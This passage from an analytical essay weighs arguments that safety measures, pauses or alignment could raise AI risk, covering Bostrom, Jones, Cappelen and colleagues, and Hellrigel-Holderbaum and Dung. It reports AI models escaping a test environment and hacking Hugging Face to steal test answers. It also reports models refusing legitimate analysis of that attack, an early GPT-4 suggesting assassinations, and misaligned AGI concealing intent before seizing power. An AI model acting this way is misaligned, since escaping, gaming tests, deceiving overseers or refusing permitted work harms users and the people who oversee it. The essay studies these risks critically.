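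The last row shows how much of the reason to hurry is ordinary mortality. If other medical advances had already cut death rates, somebody who cared about the future could wait decades for a safer system. Even the prospect of such advances would be a reason to wait. In Bostrom's example, people who learn that deaths from ageing will fall by 90 per cent within five years might reasonably wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live to see it.

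### Risking extinction for economic growth

In 2024, the economist Chad Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) explains Jones's model for non-economists and then extends it.

In the simplest version, people run a powerful AI for T years and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and the yearly chance of extinction is x. Writing u(c) for the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption c, expected wellbeing is proportional to

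u(c) × e^(−xT)

Running the AI slightly longer adds wellbeing through growth, at the rate g × c × u′(c), and puts existing wellbeing at risk, at the rate x × u(c). People should switch it off when these are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / x

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans currently put it at about 6. It rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money is less useful to them. With growth of 30 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, they should run the AI until a year of life is worth 30 times their yearly consumption.

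How long people should run the AI depends greatly on how quickly extra money loses its value. With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, they should run it for 40 years and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, a standard assumption in economics. Under another common assumption, in which extra money loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 per cent. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, they should not switch it on under either assumption.

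The gap is widest if AI could make people infinitely rich. On the logarithmic assumption, they should accept almost any risk for that wealth. On the other assumption, infinite wealth would raise a person's wellbeing only from 6 units to 7, which could justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven. Bostrom notes that in Jones's work the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also lowers death rates, so the case for speed is much stronger if AI saves lives than if it only makes people richer.

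Houlden first adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year when the AI is off. This makes running the AI less attractive, and in one case cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause to make the AI safer helps only if extra money keeps much of its value. Even then, it helps only if people discount the future lightly or the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.9, since a cut to 0.95 is too small at the higher discount rate. The gains from pausing reach about 3 per cent of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4 per cent.

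When people can choose how long to pause, the original results include pauses of 5 and 13 years, but only under favourable assumptions. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code sometimes returned a pause that was better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds more cases where some pause is worthwhile, so arguments against pausing that rely on the original table need to be checked against the new results.

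### Whose lives count

The most important objection to Bostrom's analysis is that it leaves out future generations. Binder's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the starting risk is 20 per cent and s is 0.1. If d is the average person's chance of dying in a year, 0.025, the developer should launch at once. If d is instead the yearly chance that humanity dies out from some other cause, say 0.001, the developer should wait 30 years, until the risk has fallen to 1 per cent. Ordinary deaths are terrible, but they don't end humanity, so they create much less urgency for someone whose main concern is its long-term survival.

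In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He says readers will take Bostrom's paper as an argument for speed, and he accuses Bostrom of setting up an easy defence, since Bostrom can always reply that he was only exploring one perspective.

In reply to similar criticism on an online forum, Bostrom said he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct by itself, but that it might be part of a better view, so it is worth examining. He also argued that governments come closer to this view than to one that counts all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations.

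One critic answered that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction. This seems right, and even a fairly modest concern for the future would make a large practical difference. In the first timing table, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is about 19 per cent. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of their descendants, they could wait about ten years longer and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent, which is two-thirds lower.

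How much people care about extinction is uncertain. A defender of the paper pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is some evidence that not everyone shares Häggström's priorities, but it doesn't show that people would accept a one-in-five chance of extinction.

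### Consent and unequal gains

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he doubts that they would. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey to support this, and Bostrom has none showing that people would accept the risks in his tables.

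Bostrom answers that analysing the options is separate from deciding who should choose. A patient, for example, may want to know the odds before deciding. He also expects the real decision to come from a far from ideal process, so it is useful to know which way to push. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result without asking anyone else.

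People would also disagree because they have different amounts to gain. In Bostrom's timing model with 10 per cent progress, a person with 8 years left should accept a risk of about 54 per cent, and a person with 60 years left only about 13 per cent. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. He adds that the old often care about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents, and expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

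The benefits might also go mainly to the rich. If only a tenth of the population got to live 1,400 years and everyone else lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy would be 176 years. On the simple test, launching would still be worthwhile at any risk below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit most, so we can't use his thresholds to judge whether a launch would be fair.

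A forum reader made a similar point with a more extreme example. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of extinction could also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch that killed 97 per cent of people would then pass the simple test if the survivors gained enough extra years. Bostrom replied that the test shows only when life expectancy rises and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing a technology to develop.

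### Whether longer lives would follow

The arguments so far assume that a successful launch would extend life enormously. Other readers complained that Bostrom examines the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will extend life as much without superintelligence. He agrees that progress against ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, but points out that it has been slow.

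Superintelligence might also extend life much less than he assumes, which would greatly lower his acceptable risk. With 10 per cent progress and a life expectancy of 60 years after launch instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk falls from 19 per cent to about 6. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best wait then grows from eight months to almost eleven years. If he is right about the 1,400 years, a ten-year lag while doctors tested and distributed new treatments would barely change the acceptable risk, because so many centuries would still be at stake.

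Some failures could also be worse than death. Several readers feared that a few powerful people would use superintelligence to enslave everyone else. In Bostrom's models the worst outcome is that everyone dies at once, so including outcomes worse than that would lower every threshold and lengthen the waits.

An individual company can count the 31 million deaths in six months against its delay only if the delay would postpone the cures by six months. If another developer would have a similar system ready a month later, most of those people would get treatment at nearly the same time whatever the first company did. The company can't claim both that its product is urgently needed to save lives and that competitors are about to release something just as good.

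## The view that safety measures make an eventual failure worse

People who object to a delay or a strict filter usually accept that it would make the AI system itself less dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues challenge even that claim, using a comparison to a rock climber who is certain to fall.

### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen and colleagues describe a climber who is four feet off the ground and asks an onlooker for chalk. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk, she will get higher before she falls, and the fall could kill her. They conclude that giving her the chalk would be wrong.

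The onlooker doesn't need to know how bad each fall would be. There might be spikes on some parts of the ground and pillows on others, so that a lucky fall from high up does less harm than an unlucky one from low down. It is enough that higher falls are worse on average. Applied to AI, this version of the argument has four premises:

- Certain failure: a safety failure will occur.
- Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
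- Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
- Common decency: if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

If failure is certain, there will be a first failure whether or not the developer adds the safeguard, so we can compare its size in the two cases. The comparison premise implies that the AI will be more powerful at that point if the developer adds the safeguard. The getting worse premise implies that the world will then be worse, and common decency implies that the developer should therefore leave the safeguard out. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

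Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would also work. Even the early, "small" failure that is preferable on their argument would therefore be a disaster.

### Which safeguards are like chalk

The argument doesn't cover every precaution. Besides sterilising surgical instruments, Cappelen and colleagues exempt locking the front door, labelling hospital medicines and using checklists to maintain aircraft. Locking a door doesn't help burglars become more dangerous. Checklists may have encouraged airlines to fly larger planes, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this. Cappelen and colleagues would worry more if engineers were working towards vehicles that carried millions of passengers. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety, where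 one accident might set off others.

AI safeguards differ in whether they make an eventual failure worse. Training that makes a model reliable enough to sell can do so if the company spends the income on building a stronger model. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen is less likely to, unless the company could not have released the model without it.

A worldwide pause in development would stop AI from becoming more powerful, so the comparison premise would be false while the pause lasted. If only one company paused, the premise might still be true, because AI would continue to advance elsewhere. In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that pausing or halting AI is the main thing safety advocates want. Another accepted that the argument counted against alignment methods they had proposed themselves.

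### Whether failure is certain

Optimists deny that AI is bound to fail. Cappelen and colleagues answer that expecting fewer disasters is not enough, because the next disaster will be worse the longer it takes to arrive. They argue that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they see three obstacles to this.

One proposed obstacle to AI safety is that every safeguard depends on a bottleneck, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch, that is never completely reliable. Another, called the perfection barrier, is that safety becomes harder to achieve as it requires more precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without any precision. The last obstacle is fluctuation. AI could help people improve safety, but the balance between safety and danger would still shift from time to time. Even if safeguards are usually strong enough, a single lapse could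 bring disaster, and the later it happens, the more powerful the AI will be.

These are good reasons to doubt that any safeguard will work perfectly for ever, but they don't show that one will fail within the period a developer is planning for. If bottlenecks keep the failure rate from ever falling below 0.1 per cent a year, the system will eventually fail, but the average wait can be as long as 1,000 years. If the rate keeps falling, the system may never fail. For example, a rate that starts at 0.1 failures a year and shrinks by a tenth every year leaves a 39 per cent chance of no failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats catastrophe as avoidable, because a badly aligned system may lack the permissions it needs to do harm and people may contain a serious failure before it spreads.

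An invented example shows how much depends on certainty. Suppose that an AI system's power starts at zero and grows by 1 a year, and that the damage equals its power when it first fails. Only the next five years count, perhaps because researchers will then have a permanent fix. If the system fails at a rate of f a year, the chance that it lasts t years without failing is e^(−ft). Adding up the damage from a first failure at each moment over the five years gives

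expected damage = (1 − (1 + 5f) × e^(−5f)) / f

| Failure rate per year | Chance of a failure within five years | Average power at first failure, if there is one | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 1.99 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 2.29 | 0.90 |

A safeguard that cuts the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 raises expected damage by about half, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict, but one that cuts it to 0.1 lowers expected damage slightly. Failures are larger at a rate of 0.1 than at any of the higher rates, but about 60% of the time no failure happens.

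If the rate starts at 1, a safeguard has to remove about 89 per cent of the risk before it does any good. But if the rate is already below about 0.36, any further reduction helps. A developer would therefore need to know how unsafe its system is before using this argument to withhold a modest safeguard.

With no time limit, failure is certain at every rate in the table, and expected damage is 1/f. It rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 10 as the system gets safer, as it does for the doomed climber. With a limit of 20 years instead of five, cutting the rate from 0.25 to 0.1 raises expected damage from 3.8 to 5.9.

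Large competing risks weaken this argument for withholding safety measures. If a rival's system might well cause a catastrophe first, the developer can't be certain that its own system will ever fail.

### Whether later failures are worse

Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further can't make the fall worse. Cappelen and colleagues say that if there is a limit to the damage a system can do, their argument applies only until the system might do that much. They doubt that there is such a limit for AI, because it could do worse things than kill everyone, such as torturing people forever.

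Suppose damage in the example can't exceed 1, the level the system reaches after a year. At the four failure rates in the table, expected damage is then 0.63, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35. Halving the rate from 1 to 0.5 still increases expected damage slightly, but cutting the rate to 0.25 now reduces it. If the system could already do the maximum damage today, every improvement in safety would help, because it would make a failure less likely without making it more damaging.

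Mitigators accept that AI will fail and try to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks as prevention. They also think that harm is harder to undo than to cause. Anyone can make ripples by throwing a stone into a pond, but smoothing them out would take very fine control, and some harms, such as death, can't be undone at all.

They add that mitigation could do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. This is correct if damage grows at an increasing rate the later failure comes. For instance, if damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 3 does 9 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 5 does 13 on average. However, they give no evidence that mitigation would spread out the timing of failures in this way.

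They accept some mitigation. If an AI were about to infect somebody with a virus, their argument would not count against developing an antiviral. They also say that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because they make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a control outside the model, such as a limit on which computers it can reach. Such a control makes an escape less likely and reduces what an escaped system can do.

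### What happens after the first failure

Holists object to comparing outcomes by the size of the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. An onlooker can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it raises the death toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000.

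Cappelen and colleagues answer that the onlooker knows the later attacks will come whatever happens to the village. Nobody can be sure of this with AI. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and an AI that seemed safe might attract more investment and bring the final disaster forward. They also point out that a superintelligent AI might ignore humanity. That possibility helps their case against the holist, but it makes the future less certain than the climber's fall.

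Another holist reply is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a catastrophe. Bostrom uses timing models to weigh those benefits against the risk of catastrophe for people alive today. Cappelen and colleagues regard any such calculation as a gamble, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

Holists can also argue that people learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The authors reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later climb too. In a footnote, they consider the response that a bad enough fall might end all climbing for good, while a mild one would not. They find this somewhat naive but admit they can't refute it.

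The example with failure rates leaves out everything after the first failure. This makes sense if the first failure kills everyone or leads people to remove the danger permanently. A small early failure doesn't kill everyone, so whether it is preferable to a later one depends on how people respond to it. The next table includes the damage from every failure in the five years, on the assumption that a given share of failures, large or small, prompts a correction that prevents all later ones.

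| Failure rate per year | All failures prompt correction | Half do | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 2.85 | 12.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.84 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.42 | 2.08 | 3.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

If people never correct the problem, every improvement in safety reduces the damage. Starting from a rate of 1, this is also true if fewer than about 36 per cent of failures lead to a lasting correction.

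Cappelen and colleagues have a stronger case if only early failures prompt correction, perhaps because people later depend on AI too much to change course. Suppose every failure in the first year prompts correction and no later failure does. Cutting the failure rate from 2 a year to 1 then raises total damage from 3.5 to 4.7, because the first year more often passes without a failure to learn from. But cutting the rate further, to 0.5, lowers the damage to 3.8.

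### Accidents as warnings

In a sequel, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that accidents could lead governments to ban research into more powerful AI. In their "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody halts AI research, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have halted the research in time.

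They point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that the accident at Three Mile Island, which injured no one, made it harder to build nuclear reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting bigger. They think an accident would lead to a ban only if AI had clearly caused it and the problem didn't look like something engineers could fix with a small change. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely.

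This fits poorly with the story of the climber. Withholding chalk is supposed to help because a low fall does less damage, but small accidents are also the least likely to persuade anyone to give up AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that accidents would work as warnings. Companies could dismiss a small one as a glitch, and a very large one might come too late. There might be no warning at all, since a misaligned AI could behave well until it was strong enough to take over. They add that people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when demanding reform afterwards, and they question whether it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come.

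In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they want people to make use of accidents that happen, and never to cause them. They also deny that they favour "allowing" accidents in the morally relevant sense, which they reserve for cases such as when someone who would ordinarily be expected to help knows they could have prevented the accident.

This defence may work for a researcher who decides to campaign for a ban instead of improving safeguards, but not for a developer that has a filter ready, knows it would stop an attack and leaves it off. The public expects developers to prevent accidents with their own products, so the developer would be allowing the harm even by the paper's definition.

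Counting lives doesn't settle the matter either. With about 8 billion people in the world, an accident that killed 10,000 would, on a simple count, be worth accepting if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 800,000. No one could measure an effect that small, or even tell whether the accident had raised or lowered the chance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how governments respond. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Several experts told Kahn and Forlini that the incident could finally bring regulation.

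American lawmakers responded within days. One bill would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models, and another would require independent security audits (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). In September, ten House members wrote to their leaders about "these warning shots" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*), but the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

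By early December, federal lawmakers were still discussing what to do. The heads of the largest AI companies had signed an accord with President Trump, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Democrats hope to pass binding rules after they take control of Congress in January. They may have public support, since more than half of voters in an exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The attack hasn't yet produced the kind of correction that the argument depends on, but less than five months is too short to conclude that it will lead to nothing.

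Some people also drew the opposite lesson from the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that American models had refused to help analyse it because the work looked too much like hacking. The company used a Chinese model instead, and Delangue called for open models without such restrictions. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes the general point that an accident does less to restrain AI if it seems to call for more investment or wider use.

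### Evidence of lasting reform

Researchers can credit an accident with a reform only if they can show that the reform would not have happened without it. This is hard even in the recent case of the Senate talks, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reports that the main motive for the talks was a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Comparing countries or industries that had similar accidents but different political conditions might help separate such causes.

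Researchers would also need to count the accidents that changed nothing, because studying only famous disasters will make accidents look more useful than they are. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT in a series of attacks on the Mexican government between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacks drew little attention. Repeated warnings can even make people less careful. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* explains that many industrial disasters came after earlier faults that people had learned to ignore because nothing terrible followed immediately.

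A law would be enough only if it stayed in force after public attention faded, developers obeyed it, and it prevented failures in systems much more powerful than the one that caused the accident. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to doubt that the last condition would be met: engineers can't fully analyse what went wrong inside an AI's mind, so they may not know what to correct.

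Finally, anyone arguing for withholding a safeguard would need evidence that people learn more from real harm than from a near miss. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves think that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban. A developer could keep its safeguards, record what they stop and publish the results. Kahn and Forlini report that the American government became much more willing to intervene after Anthropic introduced a Mythos model in April 2026. In June, President Trump invited companies to let the government test new models for 30 days before release. The model's ability to find security flaws had alarmed officials, and the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened.

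## The view that aligning AI raises the risk of misuse

Some safeguards lower one risk but raise another. Alignment training may be an example, because making an AI less likely to pursue dangerous goals of its own also makes it more useful to a dictator.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do virtually all intellectual work much better than people. They call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. In their view, AGI could cause a catastrophe whether or not it is aligned.

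### Both sides of the dilemma

A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, and with nobody able to interfere. An AGI that could overpower humanity would therefore have a reason to do it, even if it had nothing against people.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw on the philosopher Simon Friederich for the other side of the dilemma. Friederich argued in 2023 that a fully aligned AGI would do whatever its operators wanted and would give them far more power than any existing technology. They could use it as a weapon or to run a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Friederich expects that even benevolent first operators would eventually change for the worse or be replaced by worse people.

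Friederich regards misalignment as mainly a transition risk, because it largely disappears once people know how to align AGI, and misuse as mainly a state risk, because it lasts as long as aligned AGI exists. The misuse risk therefore depends on how far ahead we look. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over fifty.

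### A model with two outcomes

Suppose that developers succeed in aligning an AGI with probability s. If they fail, misalignment causes a catastrophe with probability m. If they succeed, misuse causes one with probability u. The total risk is then

catastrophe = (1 − s)m + su

Raising s replaces some of the danger of misalignment with the danger of misuse, so it helps only if m is greater than u. The table uses invented figures, with m = 0.3.

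| Misuse risk u | Total risk at s = 0.5 | Total risk at s = 0.6 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 18% | −2 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 35% | 36% | +1 |

On this view, better alignment can raise total risk even if it takes no extra resources and causes no delay, because people face the danger of misuse only when alignment succeeds. This differs from the earlier formula for independent risks, in which a safeguard with no drawbacks could never raise total risk.

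The bottom row assumes that u stays at 0.4, so it is not by itself a reason to withhold alignment. If limits on who could use the AGI cut u to 0.1, total risk at s = 0.5 would fall from 35 to 20 per cent. Raising s to 0.6 would then lower it to 18 per cent. A developer worried about misuse would do much better to reduce u than to leave its system misaligned.

The model also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. With m = 0.3 and u = 0.2, better alignment would do harm if a catastrophe from misuse were more than 1.5 times as bad as one from misalignment. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, because evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers train AI to be kind and can monitor it closely. A human ruler might also act out of sadism or revenge. But Davidson accepts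 that training must have at least partly failed for an AI to seize power, and that future training may reward success at tasks much more than kindness. In the forum discussion of the piece, one commenter recalled that several people had previously considered the question and decided that human takeover would probably be better. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has seen either kind of takeover.

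### Whether a misaligned AGI would seize power

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the first side of the dilemma. One is that extreme power may be little more useful to an AI than moderate power, while trying to overthrow humanity has drawbacks. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI could overthrow humanity easily, and that some goals have no natural limit. An AI that wanted to maximise pleasure could always use more resources, unlike one that only wanted to have fun tonight.

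The other objection is that AGI might follow a collection of habits learned in training instead of consistently pursuing one goal. The reply is that we should expect any AGI to be able to plan, because planning is so useful. Even an AGI that doesn't plan might have learned to seek power, because training reinforces habits that work.

They don't claim to have proved that a misaligned AGI would take over, and they accept that some designs would be less dangerous. An AI with limited goals, or one that relied on habits, might have little tendency to seize power even if it were misaligned. In the two-outcome model, m would be lower for such a system, so developers would gain less by aligning it.

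### Why the tradeoff is not inevitable

Friederich's argument relies on defining alignment as doing whatever the operators want, since an AI aligned in this sense will help its operators do harm when they want to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that designers could align an AGI with a much larger group than its operators. If that group included everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders whose interests the AGI could ignore.

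Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough for anyone to use it in a long and complicated plot. But an AGI might also obey well enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still take over later.

Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned AI shares its operators' goals now but may become misaligned if those goals change. A dynamically aligned AI adapts to such changes, which makes it easier to misuse over a long period. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the conflict a contingent tradeoff because it depends heavily on the kind of alignment that developers achieve and doesn't follow from the concept of alignment.

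Partial alignment can also make a developer more willing to release a dangerous system. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which an AI is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society. The developer may release it anyway, since others would bear much of the harm. A small improvement in alignment could therefore make things worse, even though a large one would make them better.

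### Which techniques make misuse easier

Companies usually align a model by having people or another AI rate its answers, then training it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to someone planning an attack, while harmlessness makes it more likely to refuse.

Guest and colleagues give an example of what happens without harmlessness training. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be more harmless. When a tester of the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. This version had already gone through one round of alignment training, though nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release it.

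Harmlessness training should make misuse by ordinary users less likely. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that users keep finding ways around it and that a small amount of further training can undo it. A model's designers, or anyone who steals it, can also use the same techniques to give it malicious goals. The inventors of constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies the feedback, acknowledged that their method makes it easier to train harmful systems.

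Representation engineering has a similar weakness. Researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a quality such as honesty, then strengthen them. They can just as easily make the model less honest by weakening the same patterns. Either change requires access to the model's internal workings, which most users have only if the developer publishes the model in full.

A third technique aims to make an AI corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes in training, but it also allows anyone who gains control of the AI to give it worse goals.

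Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep an AI's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations, including when users try to trick it. Robustness would make misuse harder, but nobody could redirect a perfectly robust AI whose original goals turned out to be bad. Giving an AGI more independence raises the risk of misalignment, but such an AGI would probably be very good at resisting misuse if it had that goal.

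The basic argument is that AI without any alignment would be extremely hard to misuse, because nobody could get it to do anything reliably. This is plausible, but developers seldom choose between aligning a model and not aligning it at all. A company with a finished model has already made it obedient enough to sell, and may be deciding whether to add a filter or train it further to refuse dangerous requests, both of which make misuse harder. The argument is a better reason for caution about techniques that give people finer control over what an AI does.

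### Competition, regulation and access

Some measures outside the AI system, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call uniform improvements, can reduce the risks of misalignment and misuse at once. The main example is anything that slows the race between companies or countries, since developers in a hurry neglect every kind of safety. Other examples are independent risk assessments before release, clear legal liability for harm, and rules that make sellers of computing power check who their customers are.

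Other policies involve a tradeoff. More government money for alignment research could make misuse easier if researchers spent it on the techniques described above. Publishing powerful models in full helps independent safety researchers and stops a few companies from holding all the power, but also gives malicious people a copy they can retrain.

Social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover by AI. Laws and institutions will hardly slow down a sufficiently powerful AI once it has set out to disempower humanity, though they would matter more if AI gained control gradually, as people handed over one decision after another. But a person planning to misuse AI needs access, money and often accomplices, and other people can interfere with all of these. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore favour putting more weight on governance than on narrow technical work.

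### Whether alignment work speeds up AI

A related argument is that alignment brings dangerous AI closer by making it easier to sell. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries mainly about the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines used it. Superintelligence might uncover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology, perhaps an engineered virus, that could wipe out humanity.

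A well-aligned AI could refuse to help make the virus, but Nielsen doesn't expect every AI to refuse. Armies, for example, would want systems with fewer restrictions, and other people would remove the restrictions from models they obtained. He cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

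Nielsen's main example of alignment speeding up AI is learning from human feedback. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build superintelligence. Companies will keep paying for alignment work because they need products that behave well. Nielsen would therefore prefer people who care about safety to work on governance, on slowing AI down or on defences outside the companies.

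The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objects that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, aligning it must be the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment is still only a means to safety, and that companies will supply it anyway. He compares people who concentrate on alignment to a swimmer who trains only their arms, which helps at first but eventually gives them the wrong build for racing.

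But if companies will do the alignment work anyway, a researcher who refuses to join them hardly slows them down. Nielsen's argument is strongest for new techniques that would make AI much more profitable, and weakest for ones every company already uses. Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental discoveries by alignment researchers speed up AI much, since so many people are already trying to make it more capable. But they point out that a more useful model earns more money, which its developer can spend on training the next one. They advise governments and charities to support alignment work that reduces large risks more than it increases usefulness.

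### Whether to hurry or slow down

Fear of misuse and fear of misalignment can also lead to opposite conclusions about how fast to build AGI. A company that fears what its rivals would do with aligned AGI, and trusts itself more than them, has a reason to build it first. If its main fear is that nobody knows how to align AGI, it has a reason to give researchers more time.

Suppose that a company going slowly would have s = 0.7 and u = 0.3, with u that high because a less scrupulous rival might overtake it. Hurrying would lower s to 0.5 and u to 0.1. If m is 0.3, hurrying cuts the total risk from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. If m is 0.9, hurrying raises it from 48 per cent to 50 per cent. The two policies are equally risky at m = 0.8. But most companies probably think they are more responsible than their rivals, and at most one of them can be more responsible than all the others. If they all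 hurried for this reason, alignment would be worse at every company.

### Alignment without obedience

One reply to the whole argument is that an aligned AI need not obey everyone who uses it. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse requests that could really help someone make a biological weapon, even if the person asking is probably a vaccine researcher. When Claude declines a task, it should do so openly, as a "conscientious objector". Under the constitution, Claude also need not defer to Anthropic's staff.

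This is closer to alignment with society than with an operator, and if the training worked it would lower both m and u. But Anthropic also wants Claude to put safety ahead of its own ethical judgement, in case the attempt to give it good values fails. Safety here includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. This priority is a reasonable defence against misalignment, though it leaves some power with whoever controls the oversight. A writer in Lawfare objects that treating Claude as a good person hides the fact that the real power lies with the company that builds and configures it.

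Friederich would go further and build AGI that no individual could take over. It would be an independent institution, like a constitutional court, and would protect human rights without following any particular person's wishes. Friederich calls this "unaligned", but it could count as successful alignment under a broader definition. It would also be risky if the designers got its values wrong, because they would have deliberately made it hard to control.

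### Limiting misuse by other means

Developers and governments can also make misuse harder without making AI less aligned. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping malicious people away from large computing clusters, protecting models from theft and limiting the open release of the most powerful ones. Criminal penalties could deter some misuse, and repairing software flaws would reduce the damage from the rest. These measures lower u, so they make successful alignment more valuable.

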